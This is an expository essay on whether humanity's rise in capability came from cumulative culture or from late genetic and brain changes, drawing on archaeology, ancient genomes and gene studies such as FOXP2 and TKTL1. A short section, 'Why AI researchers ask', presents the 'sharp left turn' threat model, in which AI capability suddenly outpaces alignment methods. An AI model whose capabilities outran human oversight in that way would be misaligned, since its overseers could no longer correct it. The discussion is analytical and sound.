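# Whether humanity's jump in capability came from cumulative culture or from changes in the brain

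## What has to be explained

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, and they still have the same organs and nearly the same bones. Chimpanzees live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa and use simple tools of wood and stone, while humans live on every continent, number more than eight billion and have sent people to the Moon. The capability jump is the growth in what humans can do, from ape-like tool use to worldwide technological dominance. Researchers disagree about its cause. Some point to a late change in the brain, and others to a long and uneven build-up in Africa, to transmitted culture or to individual reasoning.

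The familiar figure that humans and chimpanzees share 99 per cent of their DNA comes from counting single-letter differences in the genetic code. According to the review *What makes us human*, geneticists comparing the two genomes found 35 million of these, a difference of about 1.23 per cent. The count leaves out stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced six ape genomes almost completely and found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not line up one to one with another. That range is not the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because it includes orangutans and the siamang, a gibbon, and partly reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA.

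Neither percentage measures ability. Yoo and colleagues also list a few genes that only humans have and that geneticists link to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. A few such genes could matter more than millions of changed DNA letters elsewhere. In any case, the brain is the great exception to the similarity between human and ape bodies. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins (members of the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line) had brains of around 350 ml, while *Homo sapiens* late in the Old Stone Age averaged 1,499 ml.

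### The stages of the jump

The main steps have very different dates. Archaeologists write "ka" for "thousand years ago".

- About 3.3 million years ago, hominins at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya struck large sharp flakes from stone. These are the oldest flaked tools known, though Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, estimates from the spacing of early sites that flaking began nearer 3.9 million years ago. Toolmaking then went on in Africa without a clear break until at least 1.5 million years ago, according to *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*.
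- Between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, brains grew. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined measurements of 233 fossils and found little net change before that interval, a second standstill from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, and then growth again until about 10 ka. Handaxes, which are stones flaked on both faces to make a cutting edge, appear about 1.75 million years ago.
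- About 300 ka, *Homo sapiens* appears in Africa. So does the Middle Stone Age, the African archaeological period that lasted until about 30 ka.
- From 70 ka, people in Africa began to live in a wider range of habitats, from forest to desert, and about 50 ka a small population spread out of Africa. Living Eurasians trace most of their ancestry to it, according to *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*; earlier migrants left them few genes or none. The Upper Paleolithic, the Eurasian period known for cave art, blades and ornaments, runs from about 50 to 12 ka.
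- About 12 ka, the first signs of domesticated plants and animals appear, a date given in *The archaeology of climate change*.
- A little over 5 ka, people in Mesopotamia and Egypt began to write.
- From about 1760 CE, industry took hold in Britain, at first with water power and then with coal.

A writer may mean any of these by "the jump", and their likely causes differ. Early flaking depended on the hand as well as the brain. Key suggests that chimpanzees never took it up partly because their short thumbs give them a poor precision grip. One old hypothesis about the growth of the brain is that better food supplied the energy for a larger brain, which in turn made foraging cleverer. Farming began as the last glacial period gave way to a warmer climate. About 200 generations separate the first writing from the first factories, which is very little time for natural selection to rebuild a brain.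 Historians of industry look instead to things like trade, institutions and coal. *Homo sapiens* had lived through about 96 per cent of its history before anyone farmed, so a theory of how the species arose leaves most of the visible growth in human power unexplained.

### The basic terms

Social learning is learning from other individuals, or from what they make, rather than by one's own trial and error. Many animals do it. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) describes how meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced. But the meerkats add nothing to the habit once they have it.

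Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people have improved over generations by social learning, until no one could invent it alone. In the ratchet effect, people keep these improvements, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. The name refers to a ratchet, whose angled teeth let a wheel turn only one way. The psychologist Michael Tomasello popularized the image in the 1990s. Mesoudi and Thornton reduce the process to four conditions: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change from them, performance improves as a result, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvements.

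Homing pigeons also meet these minimal conditions. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, a pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one, over five "generations". By the end, the birds in these chains flew shorter routes than birds that flew alone or in unchanging pairs. But a route home can only get so short, whereas human techniques branch, combine and take on new uses. Iron hinges developed for castle and cathedral doors, for example, were later used on ships' rudders. Mesoudi and Thornton know of no other species that does this.

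The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed the much harder test, which requires that no individual could have invented the result. They give the example of the !Kung in the Kalahari and the Inuit in the Arctic, who have the same kind of brain and each rely on their own knowledge of food, tools and weather, which nobody could work out in a lifetime. Chimpanzees have traditions and some teaching, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence of ratcheting beyond three-part tools.

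Anatomical modernity means having the skeleton of living people, including a small, light face, a chin and a rounded braincase. These features did not appear together. The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, have faces much like ours and brains within the present range of size, but their braincases are long rather than round, as *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* describes. "Anatomically modern by 300 ka" therefore describes the face but not the shape of the head, which matters to anyone looking for a late change in the brain.

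Behavioural modernity is a disputed label for a set of traits (art, ornaments, complex tools, long-range planning) once thought to have appeared together. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, call the idea of such a package obsolete, because decades of excavation have revealed no point at which all the traits appear together. Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, keep the term for traits that are unique to *Homo sapiens*, or much more developed in it than in Neanderthals. That use is harmless as long as nobody infers a single date from it, let alone a single cause.

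### Three questions in one

Much of the argument about the jump runs together three questions that could have three different answers.

One question is what made cultural accumulation possible. At some date, some population of hominins became able to keep improvements and build on them, and an answer would identify the abilities or ways of living this required. Faithful copying and language are the usual candidates. Key cites evidence from stone tools that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. If that date is right, changes in the last hundred thousand years cannot have made accumulation possible, though they may have sped it up.

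Another question is what set the pace of accumulation, which can stall or reverse even among people fully capable of it. Scerri and Will describe an African record in which innovations appear in different regions at different times and last for different lengths of time, with long periods of no change. On their account, human populations took many millennia to reach the critical mass needed for culture to accumulate as it does now. Explanations of the pace therefore tend to cite factors that rise and fall, such as the number of people in contact with one another or the risk of going hungry.

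The last is what distinguishes living humans from living apes. Psychologists can study this directly by giving the same task to children and chimpanzees. But living humans have traits that resulted from cultural accumulation as well as traits that caused it. Small teeth are an example of a result. Key reviews the argument that teeth could shrink because hominins already cut and pounded their food. Some mental traits may also be results, so a real difference between children and chimpanzees need not be what started the accumulation. Some of the difference may not be genetic, since the children have grown up among people who talk, count and use tools.

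The philosophers Planer and Pain distinguish actual from potential difference makers. A fire needs both a struck match and oxygen, but the oxygen was there all along, while the match went from unstruck to struck. They call the match an actual difference maker and the oxygen only a potential one. Which of the two a factor is depends on the interval under study. The brain roughly quadrupled in size between the common ancestor and *Homo sapiens*, so it is a candidate for an actual difference maker over that interval. Between the first writing and the first factories, it is much more like a potential one. The theory of a late change in the brain depends on whether the brain changed in some important way between 300 and 50 ka.

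They also separate causes that vary by degree, such as population density, with effects that vary accordingly, from abilities that a species either has or lacks. An ability that a species keeps once it has it cannot by itself explain a record that comes and goes, though it could still explain what made accumulation possible.

### Why causes that multiply have no fixed shares

We could divide the jump into percentages due to culture and to the brain if their effects added together. For example, if two streams feed a lake with 60 and 40 litres a second, damming either one removes only its own flow, so the first supplies 60% of the inflow and the second 40%.

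Now suppose that the causes multiply, so that what people can do (their output) equals their individual ability to learn and reason times the stock of knowledge available to learn from. Both factors start at 1, so output is 1. Each then rises tenfold, and output goes to 10 × 10 = 100, a gain of 99. Undoing the rise in either factor would reduce output to 10, a loss of 90, so each factor appears to account for about 91 per cent of the gain (90/99). Both calculations are correct, but the two "shares" sum to 182 per cent because most of the gain required both rises, and each calculation counts all of that joint gain towards one factor.

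Adding the factors one at a time does not show how much each contributed, because the result depends on the order. Whichever factor is added first raises output from 1 to 10, which is 9 per cent of the total increase, and the other accounts for the remaining 91 per cent by raising it from 10 to 100.

When two factors multiply together and grow equally, it is fair to credit each with half of the increase. When they grow unequally, the shares depend on the method used to calculate them. If one factor rises a hundredfold and the other doubles, output goes from 1 to 200. Taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, gives the factors 87 and 13 per cent of the increase. Averaging each factor's contribution over the two orders in which they could have changed, a method borrowed from game theory, gives them 75 and 25 per cent. Both methods yield shares that sum to 100, and no fact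 about the history of the two factors shows which method is right.

There is good reason to think human capability is closer to a product of the ability to learn and the culture available to learn from than to a sum of the two, though nobody has shown that it is a simple product. A library is worth little to an animal that cannot learn from it, and a gifted learner with nobody to learn from has to start from scratch. The two factors also changed each other through gene-culture coevolution, in which culture changes which genes natural selection favours and those genes change what people can pass on through culture. Key gives the example of a small projection on the bone behind the middle finger, which steadies the joint under heavy loads. The oldest known case in *Homo erectus* is 1.42 million years old, some 300,000 years younger than the first handaxes. The projection may have made handaxes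 practical, or generations of handaxe use may have favoured the projection; too few hand bones survive to tell which. Anyone who imagines undoing one factor in such a loop must first decide whether to undo everything that followed from it.

Planer and Pain sensibly conclude that when several causes changed, each is a difference maker but none is the only one. We can still meaningfully ask which factors changed over a specified period, and what would have happened if one of them had not changed.

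### Why AI researchers ask

The question matters to some AI researchers because they treat the human jump as a precedent for a "sharp left turn", a hypothesised sudden and general gain in AI capability that methods for keeping AI aligned with human aims fail to keep up with. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. If humans owe their power mainly to transmitted knowledge, pretraining may already have given models much of what made humans powerful, and the human jump is a weaker reason to expect another one. If humans owe their power mainly to a change in how individual brains learn or reason, a comparable change in AI systems could still lie ahead.

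## The view that the brain changed late

People with skeletons much like ours lived tens of thousands of years before anyone painted a cave wall or sewed with a needle. One explanation for the gap is that the body became modern first and the brain later. The archaeologist Richard Klein of Stanford University made the best-known case for this view.

### Klein's case

Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, argued that the people who lived in Africa between 100 and 60 ka behaved much as the Neanderthals did in Europe, even though their skeletons were modern or nearly modern. Both groups flaked stone skilfully, used fire at will, sometimes buried their dead and regularly ate large mammals. But both made a small range of stone tools that hardly varied between regions or over time, and took nearly all their stone from nearby. They rarely if ever shaped bone into standard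 tools, did not fish, and left no art that Klein accepted as certain.

Klein argued that this pattern ended between 50 and 40 ka. He listed ten novelties from that time, including standard tools of bone and ivory, undisputed art, relatively elaborate graves, stone carried for scores or even hundreds of kilometres, and the first settlement of the coldest parts of Eurasia. His oldest secure date was for ostrich eggshell beads made at Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya by 46 ka. Similar signs appear in south-eastern Europe about 43 ka and in western Europe 2,000 to 3,000 years later, the order expected if migrants from Africa brought the new behaviour.

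Klein inferred a change in the brain from changes in behaviour. Earlier in human evolution, brains had grown at roughly the times when tools improved, so he thought that selection for better brains had caused both. Until about 50,000 years ago, bodies and behaviour changed slowly and together. After that, behaviour changed faster and faster while the body stayed much the same. Brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so any later change must have affected their internal organisation. In a 2000 paper, excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), Klein proposed that modern behaviour and the spread of modern humans were both "coproducts of a selectively advantageous genetic mutation".

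The mutation would also explain why people with modern skeletons stayed in or near Africa for some 50,000 years before they spread across Eurasia and displaced the Neanderthals. Neanderthals may even have replaced them in what is now Israel about 80,000 years ago. Klein considered the alternative that people had long been capable of modern behaviour but showed it only after some social or technical change. He thought this more circular than his own view, because it does not explain why society or technology changed so suddenly. But his own view had a similar problem, because in 1995 the only evidence for the date of the mutation was the change in behaviour it was supposed to explain.

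Klein acknowledged finds that did not fit this view. At the Grotte du Renne in France, excavators found shaped bone tools, pendants and the remains of huts together with teeth that look Neanderthal. If Neanderthals could imitate their new modern human neighbours, biology did not prevent them from behaving in modern ways, and Klein called the case a major puzzle. Barbed bone points from Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were dated to between 155 and 90 ka. Klein admitted that if those dates were right, modern bodies and modern behaviour might have appeared together.

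He discounted other early finds unless they were fairly numerous, showed a clear pattern and lay in sealed layers. That rule guards against beads that have slipped down from younger deposits, but it also excludes early evidence of any practice that was rare at first. Archaeologists have since reported African beads and engravings from well before 50 ka.

### Language and symbols

Klein suspected that the mutation made rapid, fully grammatical speech possible. Other researchers also treat language or symbolic thought as central, but do not adopt his date.

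The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall describes symbolic thought as the habit of breaking the world into mental symbols and recombining them, which lets people imagine things being otherwise. In *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, Tattersall (2008) argues that the biological change came with the origin of the species, which he dates to between 200 and 150 ka. The whole skeleton changed then, from the skull to the ribs and pelvis, and he thinks the same genetic reorganisation altered the brain. In his view, the new capacity went unused until a cultural invention, most plausibly language, led people to use it. He compares it to feathers, which the ancestors of birds had for millions of years before they flew.

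Tattersall has two main objections to the idea of a mutation 50,000 years ago. It would have had to change cognition without leaving any mark on the skeleton, and its carriers would have had to replace people with identical skeletons all over the Old World in a very short time. He concedes that neither is impossible.

His alternative proposes a different cause as well as an earlier date. If brains were ready by 150 ka, then whatever set off the new behaviour later was something people learned from one another. The weakness of this view is that the ability would have gone unused in the meantime. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and natural selection does not preserve an ability for future use. The capacity must therefore have been a by-product of something else, or have had some early use that archaeologists cannot detect.

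The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky narrow the change to one mental operation, which they call Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. For example, "red" and "boats" make "red boats", which can combine with "saw", and so on without limit. They argue that such an operation cannot exist in partial form, so it must have arisen in a single step. Chomsky thinks it served thought before speech. According to Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago*, the linguist Riny Huybregts built on this idea by proposing that people had language as a purely internal system before 125,000 years ago and began to speak it only later.

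Even if Merge has no halfway form, the inference that it came from a single mutation is shaky. A brain could gain an all-or-nothing ability through the last of many small changes, just as water freezes after a gradual fall in temperature.

### How anyone could test it

A change in the brain's organisation, unlike a change in its size, leaves little or no trace on the inside of a skull. Neanderthal skulls differ strikingly in shape from those of living people, but Klein did not think anyone could tell whether the difference affected how Neanderthal brains worked. He accepted that this made his hypothesis very hard to test. Critics objected that an explanation no evidence could contradict should not be called a theory.

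Klein answered that genetics might provide the evidence that fossils had not. If geneticists could identify genes behind modern communication and thought, they could estimate when those genes last changed. In 2002 a team based mainly in Germany appeared to have done this for a gene linked to speech. In *New Evidence Supports Klein* (Stanford Magazine, 2002), Klein predicted that more such genes would follow. He expected some to be hundreds of thousands or millions of years old, but he said the last changes important for cognition would date from roughly 50,000 years ago. This prediction is testable, and geneticists have since had more than twenty years to confirm it.

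### FOXP2

The gene was *FOXP2*, which regulates other genes. Geneticists found it by studying a family in which fifteen people over three generations had trouble making the rapid sequences of movements that fluent speech requires, and trouble producing and understanding language. All fifteen had one damaged copy of the gene, according to Fisher (2019) in *Human genetics*.

*Molecular evolution of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language* (Enard, Przeworski and colleagues, 2002) compared the protein that the gene encodes across species. Apart from two repetitive stretches, the protein had changed at only one position in the roughly 130 million years of evolution that separate the mouse from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. It then changed at two positions in the human line alone. To date these two changes, the team sequenced 14,063 letters of nearby DNA in 20 people, seven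 from Africa and the rest from other continents.

They were looking for a selective sweep. If a new variant is so useful that it replaces all the others, the DNA on either side of it spreads too, and for a while everyone has nearly the same copy of that stretch. New mutations then accumulate, but each is rare at first. A statistic called Tajima's D detects this excess of rare variants by comparing two measures of diversity:

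D = (π − S/a₁) / (standard deviation of π − S/a₁)

Here π is the average number of differences between two copies of the stretch, and S is the number of positions that vary in the sample. The correction a₁ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of copies. In a population of constant size without selection, π and S/a₁ are equal on average, so D is close to zero.

Twenty people have 40 copies, which makes a₁ about 4.25. The team found 47 variable positions, so two copies should have differed at about 11 of them (47/4.25), but they differed at about 4. D was −2.20. In a population of constant size, chance would produce such an excess of rare variants only about twice in a thousand cases.

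Enard and colleagues then simulated sweeps of different ages to see which fitted best. Assuming a constant population, they found that everyone had acquired the favoured version at some time in the last 120,000 years. Population growth could push the date back, so they settled on the last 200,000 years. They wrote that this was compatible with the idea that better speech drove the expansion of modern humans, and cited Klein.

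Evidence against this date came in 2007, when geneticists found both changes in Neanderthal DNA. They later found them in Denisovans, an extinct population related to the Neanderthals. Fisher estimates that the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans lived at least 400,000 years ago, so both changes had probably occurred by then. Some geneticists suggested that the recent sweep had favoured a different part of the gene. In 2013 one team proposed a candidate, a variant that affects how another protein binds to *FOXP2*. Neanderthals lacked it, and nearly everyone alive seemed to have it.

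Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, tested the sweep again with 53 complete genomes and a larger public collection. When they pooled the 53 people, about three quarters of whom were not African, D for the gene was −1.305, among the lowest 5 per cent of values for stretches of the same length elsewhere in the genome. When they analysed the groups separately, D was −0.573 for the Africans and about −0.66 for the others, both ordinary values for those populations.

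The apparent sweep came from the mixture of people in the sample. The ancestors of non-Africans were once few in number, so their descendants are genetically similar and π, the average difference between two copies, is low. Adding a few Africans, who are genetically more diverse, introduces many new variable positions. This raises S but barely changes π, so D falls even without selection.

In the larger collection, the part of the gene that the 2002 team had sequenced still had an unusually low D among non-Africans, in the lowest 5 per cent. But a sweep confined to non-Africans could not explain an ability that everyone has. The candidate variant from 2013 could not explain it either, because Atkinson and colleagues found that 43 per cent of gene copies among the ǂKhomani San of South Africa have the old version, and the ǂKhomani San have language like everyone else. A test for selection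 more than 200,000 years ago, which compared humans with ten chimpanzees, was inconclusive.

People need two working copies of *FOXP2* to learn to speak normally, but that does not show that a change in the gene started speech. As Fisher says, we should not expect any single gene to explain human origins.

### TKTL1 and NOVA1

*FOXP2* was only one candidate. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* reports that all or nearly all living people differ from Neanderthals and Denisovans by slightly fewer than 100 changes to single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and about 30,000 changes in DNA that does not code for proteins. Researchers have paid the most attention to two of the amino-acid changes.

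One genetic difference between modern humans and Neanderthals is in *TKTL1*, a gene that is active in the developing brain. In a 2022 paper, *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, Pinson, Xing and colleagues compared the two versions of the gene in the developing brains of mice and ferrets, and in small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. The modern version led to more of the cells that produce neurons, and so to more neurons. The team suggested that modern humans therefore grew more neurons at the front of the brain than Neanderthals did, although the two had brains of similar size.

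But some living people have the "Neanderthal" version of the gene TKTL1. Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals"*, pointed this out and disputed that the change in the gene explains any difference between modern human and Neanderthal brains. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023), in their *Response to Comment*, replied that they had known of these people, who have no obvious peculiarities. They wrote that their experiments concerned the growing brain, and that whether the change had consequences later was a separate question.

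*Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, published in late 2025, examined that question using data from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. It identified 62 carriers of the old version, 46 women and 16 men. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one, so the 16 men had no modern copy. One of the women had none either. The old version had little effect on the shape of the frontal lobe or on overall cognition.

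The researchers could have missed a small effect because there were so few carriers, and volunteers for health studies tend to be healthier than average. But people without the modern version of *TKTL1* do not stand out, as they should if it had made modern behaviour possible.

The other change is in *NOVA1*, whose protein binds to RNA in neurons and affects how cells edit genetic messages. For *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) bred mice with the human version, which differs from the older one by a single amino acid. The protein bound to RNA much as before, but the mice made different patterns of calls, both as pups and as adults. Rockefeller University's *A single protein may have helped shape the emergence of spoken language* reports that a search of DNA from 650,058 people found the human version in all but six,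 whose speech is unknown because the samples are anonymous. This variant is much closer to universal than the one in *TKTL1*.

The altered squeaks are weak evidence about language, because mice do not learn words and many genes that affect the brain or the throat might change their calls. Tajima and colleagues say only that the variant possibly swept through an ancient population ancestral to all *Homo sapiens* and contributed to spoken language. Such a sweep would also be too early for the change Klein proposes at about 50 ka, because the ancestors of living peoples had begun to separate long before then.

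### The shape of the braincase

The best evidence that the brain changed late comes from skulls. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz used CT scans to reconstruct the inside of the braincase in 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils of different ages. The growing brain shapes this surface, so it roughly matches the brain's outer form. The researchers measured the positions of matching points on each reconstruction and compared them with the same measurements from living people.

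The earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils, such as those from Jebel Irhoud, have long braincases. The braincase became rounder gradually, and its shape entered the range of living people between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. In babies today, the braincase becomes round shortly before and after birth, while the brain is growing fast and forming many of its connections. Researchers have therefore suggested that genes affecting early brain development continued to change within *Homo sapiens*.

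That interval overlaps with Klein's date, and the finding weakens the objection that a late change could never show in fossils. But the change was gradual, whereas Klein proposed a mutation that acted abruptly. The interval is 65,000 years wide because twenty skulls spread over nearly 300,000 years are too few to date the end of the process closely.

More seriously, nobody knows whether a rounder brain does anything better. The shape of the braincase depends partly on the face and the base of the skull, and faces were also becoming smaller. The finding makes a late biological change more plausible but doesn't link it to any ability.

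### The argument from population splits

A different approach dates the capacity for language without identifying any of its genes. Miyagawa and colleagues, who include Tattersall, argue as follows:

1. All living peoples have full language. The world's 7,000 or so languages are built in strikingly similar ways.
2. The earliest known split among the ancestors of living people separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from those of everyone else.
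3. If the capacity for language had arisen after that split, it would have arisen in one branch. The other branch would now lack language, or have something fundamentally different.
4. No such people exist.
5. The capacity was therefore present before the split.

They dated the split using 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. Three used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, three used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, and nine used whole genomes. Each study gives an upper and a lower estimate. For the whole-genome studies, the median upper estimate is 162,000 years ago and the median lower estimate is 108,000, with a midpoint of 135,000. The Y-chromosome studies give 138,000 years ago and the mitochondrial studies 110,000. The team settled on 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000 years.

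This precision comes partly from the averaging. The studies often share methods and assumptions about how fast mutations accumulate, so an error in one may recur in others. The range is 100 to 120 ka in one whole-genome study and 176 to 210 ka in another. Geneticists who compare whole genomes also usually find that the San, one of the Khoisan peoples, separated from other populations over tens of thousands of years. These uncertainties do little to support Klein's view, because only one of the 15 studies has a range that reaches below 70 ka, and an older split would mean the capacity is even older.

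The argument also applies to capacities other than language. If Klein's mutation improved memory or inventiveness instead, and all living peoples have the improvement, the same reasoning puts it before the split. But this gives only a latest possible date, and the capacity might be far older. Miyagawa and colleagues assume that Neanderthals lacked language, but that assumption is based on archaeology, and the date of the split is not evidence for or against it.

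They also propose that language triggered the regular use of ornaments and engravings about 100 ka. This claim is much weaker, because it relies on language having appeared some 35,000 years earlier. People who had long been talking could equally well have begun to make ornaments for some other reason.

### Later gene flow and many small changes

A defender of Klein should challenge the third step, which assumes that a new ability could not have reached both branches after they separated. There are two ways it might have done so.

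A mutation could have spread by gene flow, that is, by people from different populations having children together. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* reports that some Neanderthals had a version of a gene called *KNL1* that came from the ancestors or relatives of modern humans. If a gene could spread between such separate lineages, it could surely spread between groups of *Homo sapiens*.

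A mutation that appeared at 50 ka could be almost universal today, provided that enough people moved between populations to carry it everywhere. For the mutation to spread from one copy in a thousand to 999 in a thousand, the ratio of new copies to old must rise about a millionfold, from 1/999 to 999. If that ratio grows by 1 per cent each generation, this takes about 1,390 generations, or some 39,000 years if a generation lasts 28 years. At 5 per cent, it takes about 280 generations, or 8,000 years.

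If everyone today has inherited a mutation that arose 50,000 years ago, then everyone has also inherited the DNA immediately around it from the same person. Geneticists have searched the genomes of people from many parts of the world for stretches of DNA with such a recent shared ancestor. Apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, they found no stretch whose last ancestor shared by everyone lived within about the last 400,000 years. At *FOXP2*, that ancestor lived more than a million years ago. The search left out a small part of the genome that is hard to read, so a decisive mutation could still be there, but it is unlikely that all the evidence lies in that part.

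DNA from Africans who lived around 50 ka would provide a more direct test. If the decisive variant had only just appeared, most people of the time should have lacked it. Even a few genomes could rule out particular candidates, because a variant that was already present would be too old to be the trigger Klein had in mind. Researchers could not tell from such genomes what a variant did, though, or learn from a handful of people in one region how common it was across the continent.

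Younger genomes have already been useful in a related way. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* reports that variants affecting neuron development that geneticists had thought everyone shared are highly variable in some populations.

The other way to answer the argument is to drop the assumption that a single mutation was responsible. Most human traits that geneticists have studied, such as height and test performance, depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Selection can shift such a trait by making many existing variants slightly more common, without a new mutation or a sweep that geneticists could find. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* describes as an interesting possibility that several changes, each with a fairly subtle effect, might together account for language.

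The skulls suggest that a trait shared by all living people can reach its present form after populations first split. Khoisan people have round braincases like everyone else. If the braincase became round only after 100 ka, it did so after the first split, either because the same selection acted on shared variants in separate populations or because genes moved between them. The third step of the argument is therefore strong against a single late mutation, but weaker against a gradual shift in many genes that was already under way when the populations separated.

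This version is consistent with the genetic evidence, but it loses most of the appeal of Klein's hypothesis, because a slow shift in thousands of variants cannot explain an abrupt change in behaviour and need not have come before it. The central question in *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* is whether changes in the human genome caused cultural innovation or followed from it. People who already depended on talking and learning from others would have had more surviving children if they did both well, so selection would have favoured variants that helped them do so, a process called gene-culture coevolution.

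### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Humans continued to evolve after 35 ka. Geneticists can track how common a variant was over millennia by comparing DNA from skeletons of different periods. This method has shown, for example, strong selection for the ability to digest milk in adulthood. It can also show whether variants now associated with longer schooling or higher test scores became more or less common in a region, though most of the ancient DNA comes from Europe and western Asia.

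Genetic variants linked to schooling cannot show that early farmers became cleverer. Researchers found these links by studying living people, who in the early studies were mostly of European ancestry. One study of about 400,000 people of European ancestry found 74 such variants. In Iceland, the same variants affected the age at which women first had children more strongly than they affected schooling, so they may act mainly through decisions about family life. Nobody knows what they did among early farmers, who had no schools.

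Selection in this period may have changed human abilities slightly, and differently across regions, but it came too late to have made cultural accumulation possible. People in the Americas and Eurasia began farming independently, thousands of years after their ancestors had separated.

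## The view that there was no single revolution

The idea of a sudden change about 40 ka came from Europe, where archaeologists had been digging longest. By the 1920s they had divided the European Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, into Lower, Middle and Upper phases. In *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011), the archaeologist John Shea contrasts the last phase with the first two. Lower and Middle Paleolithic tools come in a narrow range of simple forms, and a skilled modern toolmaker can copy any of them in minutes. Upper Paleolithic people carved bone and antler, wore ornaments, made art and stored food. Their styles varied so much by region that an archaeologist can tell whether a bone bead comes from Spain, France or Germany. From the 1970s, prehistorians called this change the Upper Paleolithic revolution. After a conference at Cambridge in the late 1980s, many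 spoke of a "human revolution" that had transformed the whole species.

The break in Europe is real, but it roughly coincides with a change of population. Neanderthals made nearly all the Middle Paleolithic tools there, and *Homo sapiens* arriving from elsewhere made most of the Upper Paleolithic ones. So archaeologists can't work out from the layers of a French cave how quickly the newcomers' way of life had developed. They needed sites where the newcomers' ancestors had lived.

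Archaeologists such as Dorothy Garrod and Louis Leakey applied the European scheme when they dug in the Near East and Africa in the 1920s and 1930s. They soon found bones of *Homo sapiens* with Lower or Middle Paleolithic tools, which the scheme did not predict. Archaeologists then assumed that these people had lived just before the revolution, but the skeletons from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel are 80,000 to 120,000 years old.

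### The African finds

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued against a revolution with a long survey of the African Middle Stone Age. They found that many innovations thought to date from 40 to 50 ka had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, including blades, very small stone tools, bone tools, specialised hunting, food from rivers and the sea, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration. These innovations appeared at sites far apart in place and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people had gradually put them together in Africa and later carried them to the rest of the world. In their view, other researchers had missed this because they took Europe as the standard and did not appreciate how much archaeologists had found in Africa.

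McBrearty and Brooks still linked behaviour to biology. They noted that the first Middle Stone Age tools appear at about the same time as fossils that some researchers call *Homo helmei*. They argued that if those fossils belong to our species, *Homo sapiens* began with the Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. On this account, the important biological change came at the start, and a second one isn't needed to explain what happened later.

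Some of the best-known evidence came out after their paper. At Blombos Cave, on the south coast of South Africa, excavators found 41 perforated shells of a small snail, *Nassarius kraussianus*. The linguist Víctor Longa reports in *Una nota crítica sobre "La revolución que no fue"* (2009) that 39 of the shells are about 75,000 years old and the other two about 78,000. Perforated seashells from Morocco and Israel are older, some by more than 30,000 years. Some of the holes are natural, and people chose shells that they could thread. Beads don't help people get food, so people presumably wore them for others to see. The Blombos shells come close to meeting Klein's standard for early finds because there are dozens of them, all of one species and from one cave.

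Archaeologists also found two pieces of ochre at Blombos, an iron-rich mineral used as red pigment, with geometric patterns cut into them about 77,000 years ago. Ochre alone is weak evidence of symbolism because it also works as sunblock and as an ingredient in glue, but an engraved pattern has no such use. Longa notes that finds like these changed minds. In 1991 the psychologist William Noble and the archaeologist Iain Davidson wrote that there were no signs of symbols before about 32,000 years ago, but by 2003 Davidson accepted evidence from 70,000 years ago.

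People also used emptied ostrich eggs as light flasks, which let them travel further from water. *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?* (Sterelny and Hiscock, 2025) cites very early flasks from Varsche River in South Africa, from a tradition that lasted there from about 90 to 80 ka. At Diepkloof, another South African site, people engraved eggshells about 60 ka and repeated a few patterns many times. This repetition is better evidence of a shared convention than a single engraved object, which one person might have made out of boredom.

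Klein doubted the dates of the barbed bone points from Katanda, but if the dates hold, the points are about 90,000 years old. Shaping bone requires cutting, scraping and grinding, which is a different skill from flaking stone. The case for early bone-working no longer depends on Katanda, because people in southern Africa were carving bone between about 75,000 and 70,000 years ago.

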